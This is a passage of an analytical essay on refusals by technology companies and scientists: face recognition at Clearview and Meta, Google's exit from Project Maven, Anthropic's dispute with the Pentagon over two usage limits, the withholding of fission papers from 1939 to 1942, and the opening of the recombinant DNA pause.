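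Enforcement has not become much easier since. Vlačihová's *60 miliard tváří* ("60 billion faces") describes Clearview as a test of Europe's power to enforce its data protection law, and says the test is going badly. Burt's *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (2026) reports that the company is still contesting its British fine, arguing that face search does not amount to monitoring people's behaviour. Clearview has also argued that an order to delete its data could end its business. Google could survive such an order, so regulators may have more power over a small company like Clearview than over a giant, if they can enforce their orders.

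In the United States, the most effective tool against Clearview was a law that Illinois passed in 2008, before this technology worked well. It requires companies to get a person's consent before using their faceprint or fingerprints, with a $5,000 penalty for violations. Clearview argued that it was only making public information easier to find and that the constitutional right to free speech protected this, but as of 2023 no judge had dismissed a case on those grounds. Clearview settled one Illinois suit, brought by the American Civil Liberties Union, by agreeing not to sell its database to private companies or individuals, including the billionaires who had been using it, but the police kept their access.

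Within one week in June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM stopped offering general-purpose face recognition, Amazon suspended police use of its product for a year, and Microsoft promised not to sell to American police until a national law governed the technology. Amazon later extended its suspension indefinitely. These larger companies sold software for comparing faces with pictures that the customer supplied, and none offered a database of the general public. A police department that wanted to identify a stranger with no criminal record therefore had more reason to go to Clearview, both before and after the halts.

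It is hard to tell whether police use fell, because American police forces do not report their face searches to any national register, but the available information about Clearview's customers gives little sign of a decline. Nashville's airport police started using Clearview in May 2020, four months after Hill's article (Pipitone, *BNA Police Have Used Clearview AI Facial Recognition Since 2020*). The Bureau of Indian Affairs, a federal agency, recently sought six accounts for missing-person investigations, and Kimery (2026) found that it had already been using the service for months (*Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement*). Techdirt reports that US immigration enforcement has also spent money on Clearview, and that its officials have access to apps that can identify people by their faces.

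By 2023, Congress had not passed the national law that Microsoft was waiting for. Hill thought Congress had been close to acting in early 2020, until the pandemic took over. She had seen something similar in 2001, when the secret scanning of fans at the Super Bowl in Tampa caused such an uproar that one seller of face recognition expected to go out of business. After the September 11 attacks, everyone was calling him asking for it.

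Clearview is trying to do more than match faces. *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition* (Kimery, 2026) describes a tool that could follow a match with automated research into the person's background and associates.

### Meta's return to face recognition

Facebook used face recognition for about a decade to suggest whom to tag in a photograph, and it paid $650 million to settle a lawsuit over the feature under the Illinois law. In November 2021 Meta abandoned the feature, citing "growing concerns about the use of this technology as a whole". The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) says that Meta stopped only after it faced the legal and financial consequences.

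The decision did not last. Huang and Perloff report in *Meta Renews Work on Facial Recognition Tech as Privacy Worries Fade* that less aggressive regulators in Washington had emboldened Meta, Google and others to reconsider their approach to privacy. In February 2026 the New York Times revealed that Meta was planning a feature called Name Tag for its smart glasses, which have a camera but look much like ordinary glasses. Engineers had considered two versions, according to PetaPixel's *Meta Removes Facial Recognition Code from Ray-Ban Smart Glasses App* (2026). One would recognise only people connected to the wearer on Meta's platforms. The other would let the wearer identify strangers by face if they had a public account on a service such as Instagram.

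More than 70 organisations urged Meta to drop the plan. In March three senators, Edward Markey, Jeffrey Merkley and Ron Wyden, wrote to Zuckerberg about it (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). They accepted that face recognition could help blind people, but asked how a bystander could consent to it. They also quoted an internal memo recommending a launch in a "dynamic political environment", when Meta's likely critics would be busy with other things.

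Meta had already distributed much of the system. The code had been in the glasses' companion app since January and was on 50 million phones, according to *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026). WIRED reported on it on 4 June. The code was dormant, so it was not identifying anyone. Once active, it would have turned faces into faceprints and compared them with a database on the wearer's phone. It would also have cropped the faces it failed to recognise and stored them for later processing. EFF examined the app and confirmed the findings.

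On 5 June, a day after the report, Meta released an update that removed the code. Engadget's *Meta quietly removes face-recognition code from its smart glasses app* (2026) suggested the tool might have been meant to recognise people the wearer had already met. Whether it could have named strangers depends on which faces Meta planned to put in the database, and Meta declined to tell WIRED whether it had already created one. A spokesman, Andy Stone, said the feature did not exist and Meta had made no final decision. Meta has not promised to leave the feature out of later versions, so the removal does not amount to a new refusal.

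In August the patent office published a Meta patent on using face recognition to identify people and assemble video highlights of an evening. *Meta Patents AI Glasses to Use Facial Recognition to Identify People* (Cox, 2026) connects the patent with Meta's glasses. The patent is only weak evidence that Meta plans to sell such a feature.

Wyden and Markey opened a wider inquiry into the glasses on 29 October. Their letter was mostly about men who secretly film women and contractors who viewed intimate recordings (Gizmodo, *Senators Launch Inquiry Into Meta's 'Pervert Glasses'*, 2026). Face recognition was a smaller part of it, but the senators did ask whether people can have their biometric data deleted (Cole, *Senators Demand Meta Answer for 'Pervert Glasses' Following 404 Media Investigation*, 2026). Meta had until 25 November to answer (Mangalam, *Senators send stern letter to Meta over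 privacy risks*, 2026), and no reply was publicly known by early December.

### Whether the refusal worked

Schmidt was right that some company would cross the line. Clearview needed no scientific advance and little experience, so few kinds of AI work would be easier for someone else to do. Critics can also argue that Clearview was worse than Google would have been. Google would have launched such a product under scrutiny from journalists and regulators, whereas Clearview was giving an untested tool to the police before the public had heard of it. The large companies also refused only to sell the product, which did not stop a scraper from copying the photographs on their sites.

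Clearview and PimEyes replaced only part of what Google and Facebook withheld. They can search only the pictures they scrape. Meta also has its users' names and private photographs, and it could offer face search to tens of millions of people through an app they already have. A PimEyes user has to take a picture, upload it and pay for a subscription, while a stranger wearing Meta's glasses could notice a woman on the street and learn her name without slowing down.

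The refusal did not keep face search from being built, but for more than nine years it has helped keep it from becoming an everyday feature. It has also denied a useful tool to blind people and anyone who forgets names. The companies held back only partly out of conscience. Bosworth was proposing the feature within about three years of the prototype, Facebook's lawyers were studying whether it was legal, and work resumed as regulators became more lenient. The Illinois law and the $650 million settlement probably did at least as much as any norm among engineers to keep face search out of Meta's products.

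## Google's withdrawal from Project Maven

In 2018, thousands of Google employees objected to Project Maven, a contract to help the US military analyse drone footage. The pressure to withdraw came from them, whereas executives made the decision when IBM and Amazon cut back their sales of face recognition to the police. Google let the contract lapse and published a rule against building AI for weapons, which it dropped in 2025. In 2026 the Pentagon tried to cut another AI company, Anthropic, out of government work for insisting on two limits of its own.

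### Sorting drone video

Robert Work, then the deputy secretary of defense, set up Project Maven in April 2017. His founding memo, *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), called for the Department of Defense to "move much faster" on AI. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, American drones over Iraq and Afghanistan had recorded more video than analysts could watch, and some of it went unreviewed.

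Maven's staff wanted software to make the first pass through video footage. To build such software, people usually draw boxes around the objects in thousands of video frames and label them. A neural network trained on these examples can then mark up new footage, though an analyst still has to check the results. The Department of Defense said Maven would start with 38 classes of object, chosen especially for the fight against Islamic State. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported that the team began with only six people, but that forces fighting Islamic State were soon using its tools. Most defence programmes take years or decades to reach that stage.

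### The staff revolt

The technology site Gizmodo revealed Google's part in Maven in March 2018, as Gray (2018) recounts in *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract*. More than 3,100 employees signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking that Google leave the project and announce that it would never "build warfare technology", according to The New York Times' *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project*.

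The signers made up less than 5 per cent of a staff of over 70,000, but they included dozens of senior engineers. Gizmodo noted that they did not dispute Google's intention to avoid combat uses. They worried about what the military would do with the software after receiving it, and about Google's reputation. Software Ethics Casebook's *April 2018 Open Letter* reproduces a passage in which they also wrote that Google could not "outsource the moral responsibility" for its technology. Many of them would presumably have wanted Google to withdraw even if a competitor took over the next day.

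Google called the work "non-offensive", and a spokesman said most people had signed the petition before the company could explain the project (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *'The business of war'*). The protest continued, and by mid-May about 4,000 people had signed and about a dozen were leaving, according to NDTV's *Google Worker Rebellion Against Military Project Grows*.

Some organisers saw that one company's withdrawal might only move the work to another. The Tech Workers Coalition started a petition asking Microsoft, IBM and Amazon to stay away from Pentagon contracts too. When *Tech workers revolt*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, described the petition, it had 199 signatures, far fewer than the letter inside Google.

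In June, Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. Google was therefore abandoning work it had already begun, and doing so slowly. The same month, Pichai published AI principles under which Google would not build AI for weapons, for other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. It would keep working with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

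This was less than the signers had asked for. Software that labels trucks in a video is arguably warfare technology without being a weapon. Google had insisted that Maven was non-offensive, so it could have signed a similar contract later and claimed to be following its principles. Employees had to trust managers to interpret the rule the same way employees did.

### Maven after Google

Palantir, a data analysis company, stepped in shortly after Google withdrew and has been the project's main industry partner ever since, according to CSIS. Nobody has published a good estimate of how much time the Pentagon lost, but the speed of the replacement suggests it was not much. The skills were already spreading, and the basic methods for finding objects in pictures had been published by 2018, so Maven needed good engineers but not necessarily Google's.

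The contracts then grew much larger. In May 2024 the Pentagon awarded Palantir a five-year contract worth up to $480 million for the Maven Smart System, the software platform that came out of the project. HigherGov, which tracks federal contracts, lists it as a sole-source award, meaning Palantir had no competitor for it. A year later the Pentagon raised the ceiling by $795 million because it expected many more users, according to DefenseScoop's *‘Growing demand’ sparks DOD to raise Palantir’s Maven contract* (2025). The Pentagon's budget request for 2027 includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related battle management system. Every regional command of the US military now uses Maven, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

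Besides labeling video, the platform combines satellite images, radar, drone footage and other intelligence on a single map, and puts a yellow box around each possible target. An officer can select a target, compare the aircraft or weapons within reach by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack, and watch the result. CSIS reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, ten times as many as they could have struck before they had it. In earlier exercises, an army unit of about 20 people matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

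The Google employees who worried about repurposing were therefore right about the programme's direction, but their refusal didn't change it.

### The end of Google's weapons rule

Google removed the weapons exclusion from its principles in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who leads its AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained the change in a blog post. They described a global competition for leadership in AI, argued that democracies should lead its development, and said that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that supports national security, among other aims. In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but no longer lists uses it will refuse.

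The rule had lasted less than seven years. In 2018 the employees' power came from publicity and from skills that Google would have struggled to replace. Both can fade, and the principles gave employees no vote on later changes. Nobody outside the company could enforce the rule either. Google could delete it whenever its leaders found the reasons for it less convincing, whereas Meta, which reversed its position on face recognition more than once, could not repeal the Illinois law that made the technology expensive. By 2026 Google had agreed to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified networks.

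### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic refused much less military work than Google's protesters had wanted to refuse. US defence and intelligence agencies had used its model, Claude, since 2024, and Claude supplied the language features of Maven itself. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic let the military use Claude for analysing foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations. Of the uses at issue, Anthropic's terms prohibited only mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine attacks without a person making the decision. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical way to stop it.

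In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill people, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If so, a promise to act lawfully would not prevent much of the surveillance Anthropic feared.

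Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February 2026. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said the department had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, a category Congress created for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage military systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions, which would imply that Claude was essential to national security rather than a danger to it.

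Amodei replied that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide what the Pentagon wanted. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with Anthropic and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Because the Pentagon applied the label under two laws, two courts have ruled on it, and they reached opposite results.

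| Law behind the label | Court | Ruling | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 3252, on military procurement | Federal district court in northern California | Illegal, 27 August 2026 | Government expected to appeal |
| Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. | Legal by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October |

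The California court found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it. By then the government's lawyers had backed away from their main security argument, that Anthropic might tamper with Claude after delivery. The appeals court found "ample support" for the supply chain risk label (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). It also held that weighing the risks of new technology was the secretary's job (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

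As of 20 November, the full appeals court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected it to agree because it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. The second label stands unless the court agrees to rehear the case.

### What the refusal cost each side

Replacing Claude took the Pentagon months. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said in the spring that the department had relied on a single AI vendor and that connecting another to classified systems took a lot of work. On 10 September, about two weeks after the president's six-month period ended, Michael said about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved. Maven had switched months earlier. Michael told reporters that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much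 better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He has an obvious interest in praising the replacements, but the timetable alone shows the Pentagon could do without Claude for most purposes.

The next company to refuse will probably have less leverage, because Anthropic's refusal caused the Pentagon difficulty and gave it a reason to limit the effect of later refusals. Michael now calls dependence on one model a mistake and wants several suppliers, so the Pentagon can drop one without rebuilding its systems.

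Anthropic had more leverage where it sold something that others could not match. In April 2026, while the ban was in place, it announced Mythos, a model that was exceptionally good at hacking. News outlets soon reported that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, were using it, and senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together. Skilled engineers were scarce in 2018 and still are, but a customer cares more about whether another supplier's product would meet its needs.

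Anthropic told the appeals court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Google had lost one contract in 2018, and no government had tried to stop other companies from dealing with it. The threat of a ban like the one on Anthropic could discourage other suppliers from setting limits, even if the courts overturn that ban. In October a bipartisan group of 17 former US officials warned that the appeals ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent (2026), in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*).

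### Whether the replacements had fewer scruples

OpenAI announced a deal to supply classified systems within hours of Anthropic's expulsion. It said in *Our agreement with The Department of War* that it had asked the Pentagon to make the agreement available to all AI companies. SpaceX and Google also made agreements for classified networks. Hegseth had ordered in January that every Pentagon contract for AI services include the "any lawful use" clause, so the new suppliers probably accepted the wording that Anthropic had rejected.

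It is unclear whether the companies replacing Anthropic are less careful. OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly also agreed on a "safety layer". Amodei called it "safety theater" in a memo to Anthropic's staff, but he runs a competitor. If such a layer blocks a forbidden use in practice, it could restrain the military more than a contract term that Anthropic could not enforce. No public evidence shows that the Pentagon has used a replacement model for either of the two purposes Anthropic ruled out. The clearest change is that the Pentagon no longer depends on a supplier whose terms reserve the right to refuse those uses.

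Not all employees at the rival companies welcomed the business. Some at OpenAI and Google filed a brief, in their personal capacities, supporting Anthropic. Some Google employees evidently still held the views behind the 2018 letter after the rule was gone, but this time the company supplied the military anyway.

### The argument for staying

The best argument against these refusals is that elected leaders should control the army. Voters can remove a president who misuses drones, but nobody elected Google's engineers or Amodei, who has himself said that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. A commander facing incoming missiles would have good reason to reject that arrangement.

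Refusing might also be worse for the people under the drones. The military was going to keep flying them and analysing the footage anyway, and Google had some of the world's best researchers in computer vision. Better software might be less likely to mistake a bus for a troop carrier, and a supplier that stays can press for more testing. By leaving, Google gave up any say in how many errors were acceptable.

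The argument about accuracy needs evidence that Maven makes strikes more discriminating. The most prominent public figures, a tenfold increase in targets and a hundredth of the staff, measure speed and labour. They provide little evidence of how often the targets were correct. A faster system could also kill more civilians even if its error rate were lower.

Anthropic's experience also makes it harder to believe that a supplier can do more good from the inside. The company stayed, accepted most of what the military asked for, and held out only for two limits that had always been in its terms, but the Pentagon expelled it anyway. The argument from elections is stronger, but it mainly supports the government's right to choose its suppliers, which the California court accepted. It does not follow that any particular company or engineer has a duty to work for the government.

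## Physicists who withheld fission research, 1939 to 1942

In 1939 a few physicists, several of them refugees from fascism, tried to keep fission measurements from Nazi Germany by not publishing them. The attempt failed within weeks, but they tried again in 1940, and American journals held back fission papers until after the war. The physicists continued their fission research throughout and withheld only the publications.

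### Why the neutrons mattered

In December 1938 chemists in Germany found that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron, an uncharged particle, strikes it. This splitting, called fission, releases energy. If it also releases new neutrons, called secondary neutrons, they can split more nuclei. Let *k* be the average number of neutrons from each fission that go on to cause another one. A single fission then leads to *k*ⁿ fissions in the *n*th generation. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies out. If *k* is 2, the 80th generation contains about 10²⁴ fissions, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. Some neutrons always escape or get absorbed, so each fission has to release comfortably more than one to sustain the reaction, and in January 1939 nobody knew whether it did.

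### Szilard's campaign

Leo Szilard, an unemployed Hungarian physicist in New York, had worried about chain reactions since 1933. He had patented the idea in Britain and persuaded the government there to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in England, America and one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. The historian Weart reports in *Scientists with a secret* that leading British physicists found scientific secrecy alien and suspected that Szilard wanted the patent for the money.

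When Szilard heard about fission, he took the same proposal to Enrico Fermi at Columbia University. Fermi, who thought a chain reaction unlikely, answered "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both wanted to be conservative, which to Fermi meant playing down the danger and to Szilard meant assuming the worst.

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led a strong nuclear physics group in Paris. He warned of bombs that would be dangerous "particularly in the hands of certain governments", but he also said that nobody had decided anything yet and that he would cable if they did. Two days later Fermi wrote to Paris about other matters and did not mention secrecy. No cable came, and in mid-March the French published their discovery that fission releases neutrons.

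Physicists at Columbia had found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller then pressed to delay publication. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he agreed to follow the majority and asked the journal to wait. When he learned of the French paper, he said there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilard disagreed because nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which the Columbia group put at about two.

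On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, another refugee, cabled a friend on the Paris team with a plan. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would not print them until it was safe. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists promised support. Niels Bohr, the most eminent nuclear theorist of the time, doubted the plan would work but went along with it. A group in Washington and the editor of the *Physical Review*, John Tate, also joined, and the Paris team was now the main holdout.

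### Why Paris refused

The French replied that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, and added in a second cable that Joliot-Curie wanted to publish now. They had read that Science Service, an American news agency, had already reported in February that fission released neutrons. Those were neutrons that the fragments of the nucleus emit seconds later, too few to sustain a chain reaction. But Science Service had wrongly described the French discovery as a confirmation of the American one, so it seemed to the French that the Americans were leaking the secret and taking the credit for it.

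Weart found other reasons in the team's later recollections. Joliot-Curie believed in the international fellowship of scientists. The team thought nuclear power was much closer than a bomb, and it needed to publish first to raise money for power research. It also doubted that private manuscripts in four countries would stay out of German hands. As far as the French knew, the scheme came only from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia, and the team might have trusted it more if Fermi or Bohr had written to them. On 19 April Joliot-Curie told Szilard that he agreed with the principle, but that an agreement would work only if it covered every laboratory that could work on the question.

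This is the argument from replaceability, and the French overestimated how replaceable they were. They assumed that laboratories everywhere were working on the problem, but Weart found only one other group doing a similar experiment, at Columbia, and that group was offering to wait. Even if both groups had held back, they would probably have delayed progress by only months, because every nuclear physicist could learn what to look for from the March paper.

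George Pegram, the senior physicist who had to decide for Columbia, now gave up on secrecy. According to Szilard, Pegram was swayed by news that a physicist in Illinois already knew the results, and didn't realise that Szilard had told the physicist in confidence. The campaign delayed one of the Columbia papers by two weeks, from 1 April to 15 April.

A week later the French published their estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, so the estimate made a chain reaction look easier than it was. Weart credits this paper with convincing many physicists that the danger was real. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, while Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. The paper may also have prompted Soviet physicists to approach their Academy of Sciences. Germany's first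 "uranium club" was not very effective, according to *Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project*, but by September the army was running its own programme.

### The hold of 1940

In July 1939, Szilard wrote to Joliot-Curie that physicists might yet set up "a sort of second line of defense" around the more dangerous results still to come. When war broke out in September, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission. Those in the United States, which was still neutral, mostly kept publishing.

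Leo Szilard began by withholding his own work. In February 1940 he sent the *Physical Review* a long paper arguing that a uranium and carbon reactor would probably work, and asked the journal to delay printing it. He also used the paper as leverage in lobbying the White House. Albert Einstein, who was helping him, pointed out in a letter meant for President Roosevelt that the paper would appear unless somebody delayed it. At a meeting in late April, Lyman Briggs, the chairman of the government's uranium committee, asked Szilard to keep withholding it.

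That spring Fermi and a student, Herbert Anderson, measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons and found that it absorbs very few. Szilard suggested keeping the result secret. Fermi lost his temper, but Pegram had changed his mind since 1939 and asked Fermi not to publish.

Soon afterwards Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a draft proposing that a reactor would turn the common form of uranium into a new element, later named plutonium, that could also undergo fission. Turner had described the easiest route to a bomb without realising it. Szilard persuaded him to withhold the paper. But on 15 June the *Physical Review* published a report on the first step of Turner's process by two Berkeley physicists, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, who had not seen the connection with fission. Physicists as far away as Britain protested against its publication.

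Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin was already organising a more systematic scheme. The US government's official history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, dates his proposal to an April meeting at the National Research Council, a body that advises the government on science. Journal editors sent doubtful papers to Breit, who usually circulated them to a small subcommittee before telling the editors whether to print them. In the AIP interview *Gregory Breit* (1975), he remembered labelling the subject "isotopes" to avoid mentioning uranium. He also left Szilard out because some colleagues were prejudiced against him.

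The scheme was voluntary. The physicists designed it, and nobody ordered the journals to comply. Weart slightly overstates this in saying that the government took no part, since Briggs, who ran the federal Bureau of Standards, sat on Breit's subcommittee. The official history calls the scheme very successful.

They also tried to protect the careers of physicists who withheld papers. Szilard had suggested paying young physicists who gave up publishing, and Breit promised that the papers would eventually appear with their original dates. The promise was largely kept. APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024) describes a list of 18 withheld letters and articles that Tate prepared for print in March 1946. Two of them reported the discovery of plutonium. Tate had received them in early 1941, so they were published about five years late. Two of their authors,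 Glenn Seaborg and McMillan, later shared a Nobel Prize for the work.

### Whether silence misled Germany about graphite

Fission releases fast neutrons, but slow neutrons are much better at splitting uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that sustains the reaction. A reactor running on natural uranium therefore needs a moderator, a material whose light atoms slow neutrons down without absorbing many of them. The two main candidates were heavy water, which contains a rare form of hydrogen and was very scarce, and graphite, a plentiful form of carbon.

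In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen tested graphite for the German project. They packed bricks made by Siemens around a neutron source and measured the diffusion length *L*, roughly how far slow neutrons spread before something absorbs them. From this they worked out the absorption cross section, the effective target area that each atom presents for absorbing a neutron:

σₐ = 1/(3*N*²σₛ*L*²)

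Here *N* is the number of atoms per unit of volume and σₛ is the cross section for scattering (deflecting a neutron). A shorter *L* means more absorption. Bothe measured an *L* of about 36 centimetres for graphite. *Piles of piles* (2020) gives the correct value as about 50. His figure gave an absorption cross section of 9.2 millibarns (1 millibarn is 10⁻²⁷ square centimetres). To allow for impurities, he burned some of the graphite and measured the absorption of the ash. After subtracting this, he got 7.5 millibarns for carbon, far above the 3 that the physicist Werner Heisenberg had predicted, and concluded that carbon would hardly work.

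Heisenberg's prediction was nearly right, and boron caused most of the problem. A boron atom absorbs slow neutrons about 240,000 times as readily as a carbon atom, so seven boron atoms in a million were enough to spoil the graphite bricks. Burning the graphite also drove the boron off as gas, so the ash test did not detect it. Physicists did not fully understand how this happened until the 1950s.

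Weart argues that the course of the war might conceivably have been different if Columbia had published its low measurement of carbon's neutron absorption. German physicists gave up on carbon and relied on heavy water, which they never had enough of. Withholding the result also kept it from the British, who followed French refugees in preferring heavy water and thought carbon an unlikely choice.

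Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) reach a different conclusion about Germany in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*. They recalculated the wartime measurements because both sides had used a scattering value about a fifth too low.

| Material | Absorption reported at the time (millibarns) | Corrected absorption (millibarns) | Impurities, as parts per million of boron |
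|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens graphite, Germany | 9.2 | 7.7 | 6.6 |
| AGX, an early American graphite | 6.7 | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| Speer, from purer American coke | 5.5 | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| AGOT, from the same coke, heat-purified | 5.0 | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| Pure carbon | – | 3.2 | 0 |

On these figures, Bothe was wrong about carbon but right that German graphite was impractical. American manufacturers made graphite from petroleum coke, a residue of oil refining, and found an unusually clean supply of it in Pennsylvania. Siemens imported American petroleum coke until January 1940 and later had to use coke made from coal. The Americans nearly ruled out graphite too. *Revisiting the failure of Germany’s wartime nuclear program* (2025), a summary of this research by the journal EPJ H, says that equally discouraging tests put Fermi off graphite in January 1941, until the Pennsylvania coke turned up later that year.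 The value Pegram kept secret in 1940 therefore could not by itself have given Germany a working reactor.

Publishing the American graphite result might still have shown Bothe that his graphite was at fault. But within months Wilhelm Hanle in Göttingen traced the problem to boron in the graphite and reported it to the German project. Bothe apparently never heard about this directly. The army dropped graphite in February 1942 anyway. This is the best evidence against giving the American silence much credit, because Germany found the explanation itself and did not act on it.

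Later accounts have exaggerated the importance of Bothe's error. In a 1967 interview, Heisenberg blamed the error on air between the graphite bricks. Park and his co-authors calculate that even 1 per cent air would have more than doubled the absorption, which does not fit Bothe's data.

German priorities probably mattered more than any single measurement. Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* summarises the historian Mark Walker's view that Germany had no equivalent of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, because officials and scientists did not expect nuclear weapons to be ready in time for the war. *An Early History of Heavy Water* adds that Germany could not have matched the scale of the American industrial effort. If so, Fermi's value might have helped Heisenberg build a reactor, but a bomb would still have been a long way off.

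### What Flerov noticed

In 1942, Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving as a lieutenant in the Red Army, noticed that articles on nuclear physics had disappeared from recent foreign journals. He concluded from their absence that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin urging him to restart Soviet research and build one. A profile by Scientific Russia, *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* ("The Russian physicist Georgy Flerov was born in 1913"), says that the authorities recalled him from the front in 1943, after intelligence had confirmed the Western work.

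Flerov had a personal reason to notice the American silence, because in 1940 he and Konstantin Petrzhak had reported in the *Physical Review* that uranium sometimes splits without being struck by a neutron. The discovery should have interested hundreds of physicists. According to a Soviet account quoted by the bookseller JF Ptak Science Books, however, no American response appeared, and this helped convince Soviet scientists that the Americans were building a bomb.

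Breit's discreet label did little to hide the withholding of papers. TIME reported during the war that American scientific journals had adopted "voluntary censorship", and that the *Physical Review* had shrunk from two issues a month to one. Printing harmless fission papers would have hidden the censorship better, but most of the physicists who might have written them had gone into war work.

Flerov's letter probably gets too much credit for the Soviet bomb. Maslov's *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR* (1941) had already called for a military nuclear programme, against the advice of leading Moscow scientists. Soviet spies also supplied evidence that did not depend on reading journals. The missing papers made the American work somewhat less secret, but it is hard to say whether they sped up the Soviet bomb at all.

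### Why the hold worked in 1940 and not in 1939

The 1939 plan to withhold results on secondary neutrons failed even though only two groups had to keep quiet. They were on different continents, each expected others to publish, and the plan needed the consent of scientists in four countries. By the summer of 1940, Germany had defeated France, and British and German scientists were already withholding their work, so Breit mainly had to persuade Americans. His committee had no control over Soviet physicists, who were still free to publish.

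The war also changed what physicists thought they owed each other. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that six months earlier he would have opposed a procedure for holding back papers. Biologists and AI companies have since tried holding back publications, but without a world war as a reason for their colleagues to agree.

Unlike Szilard's cables, the 1940 hold worked through the journals. Nearly every important American physics paper passed through Tate's office, so the committee could catch a paper even if its author had never heard of the hold. Authors no longer had to trust every rival to stay silent, and a dated manuscript in Tate's files protected their claim to a discovery. The request also came from a committee of established scientists rather than from Szilard.

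These physicists gave up much less by withholding papers than they would have by refusing to do the research. They could keep their jobs, their research and eventually their credit, and they believed they were helping to beat Germany to the bomb. Tate still had the unpublished papers announcing plutonium in his files when the United States dropped a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki.

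## The recombinant DNA pause and the appeal against editing embryos

Biologists make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA from two different organisms and joining the pieces into one molecule. If they put that molecule into a bacterium, the bacterium copies the molecule every time it divides and may make the protein that the foreign gene codes for.

In July 1974 some of the scientists who had developed recombinant DNA methods asked colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments with them. These biologists stopped doing the experiments, in peacetime, whereas the fission physicists had kept working and withheld only their papers. Most of the halt ended after seven months. In 2015 some of the same scientists similarly asked researchers not to edit human embryos for birth, but within four years a researcher in China had defied the appeal.

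### The experiment Berg put off

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was studying SV40, a monkey virus that could make hamster cells grow uncontrollably. Nobody knew whether it could cause cancer in people. His student Janet Mertz planned to attach SV40's DNA to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy alongside their own, and put the combined DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The bacteria would then make as many copies of the virus's genes as the laboratory needed, a process biologists call gene cloning.

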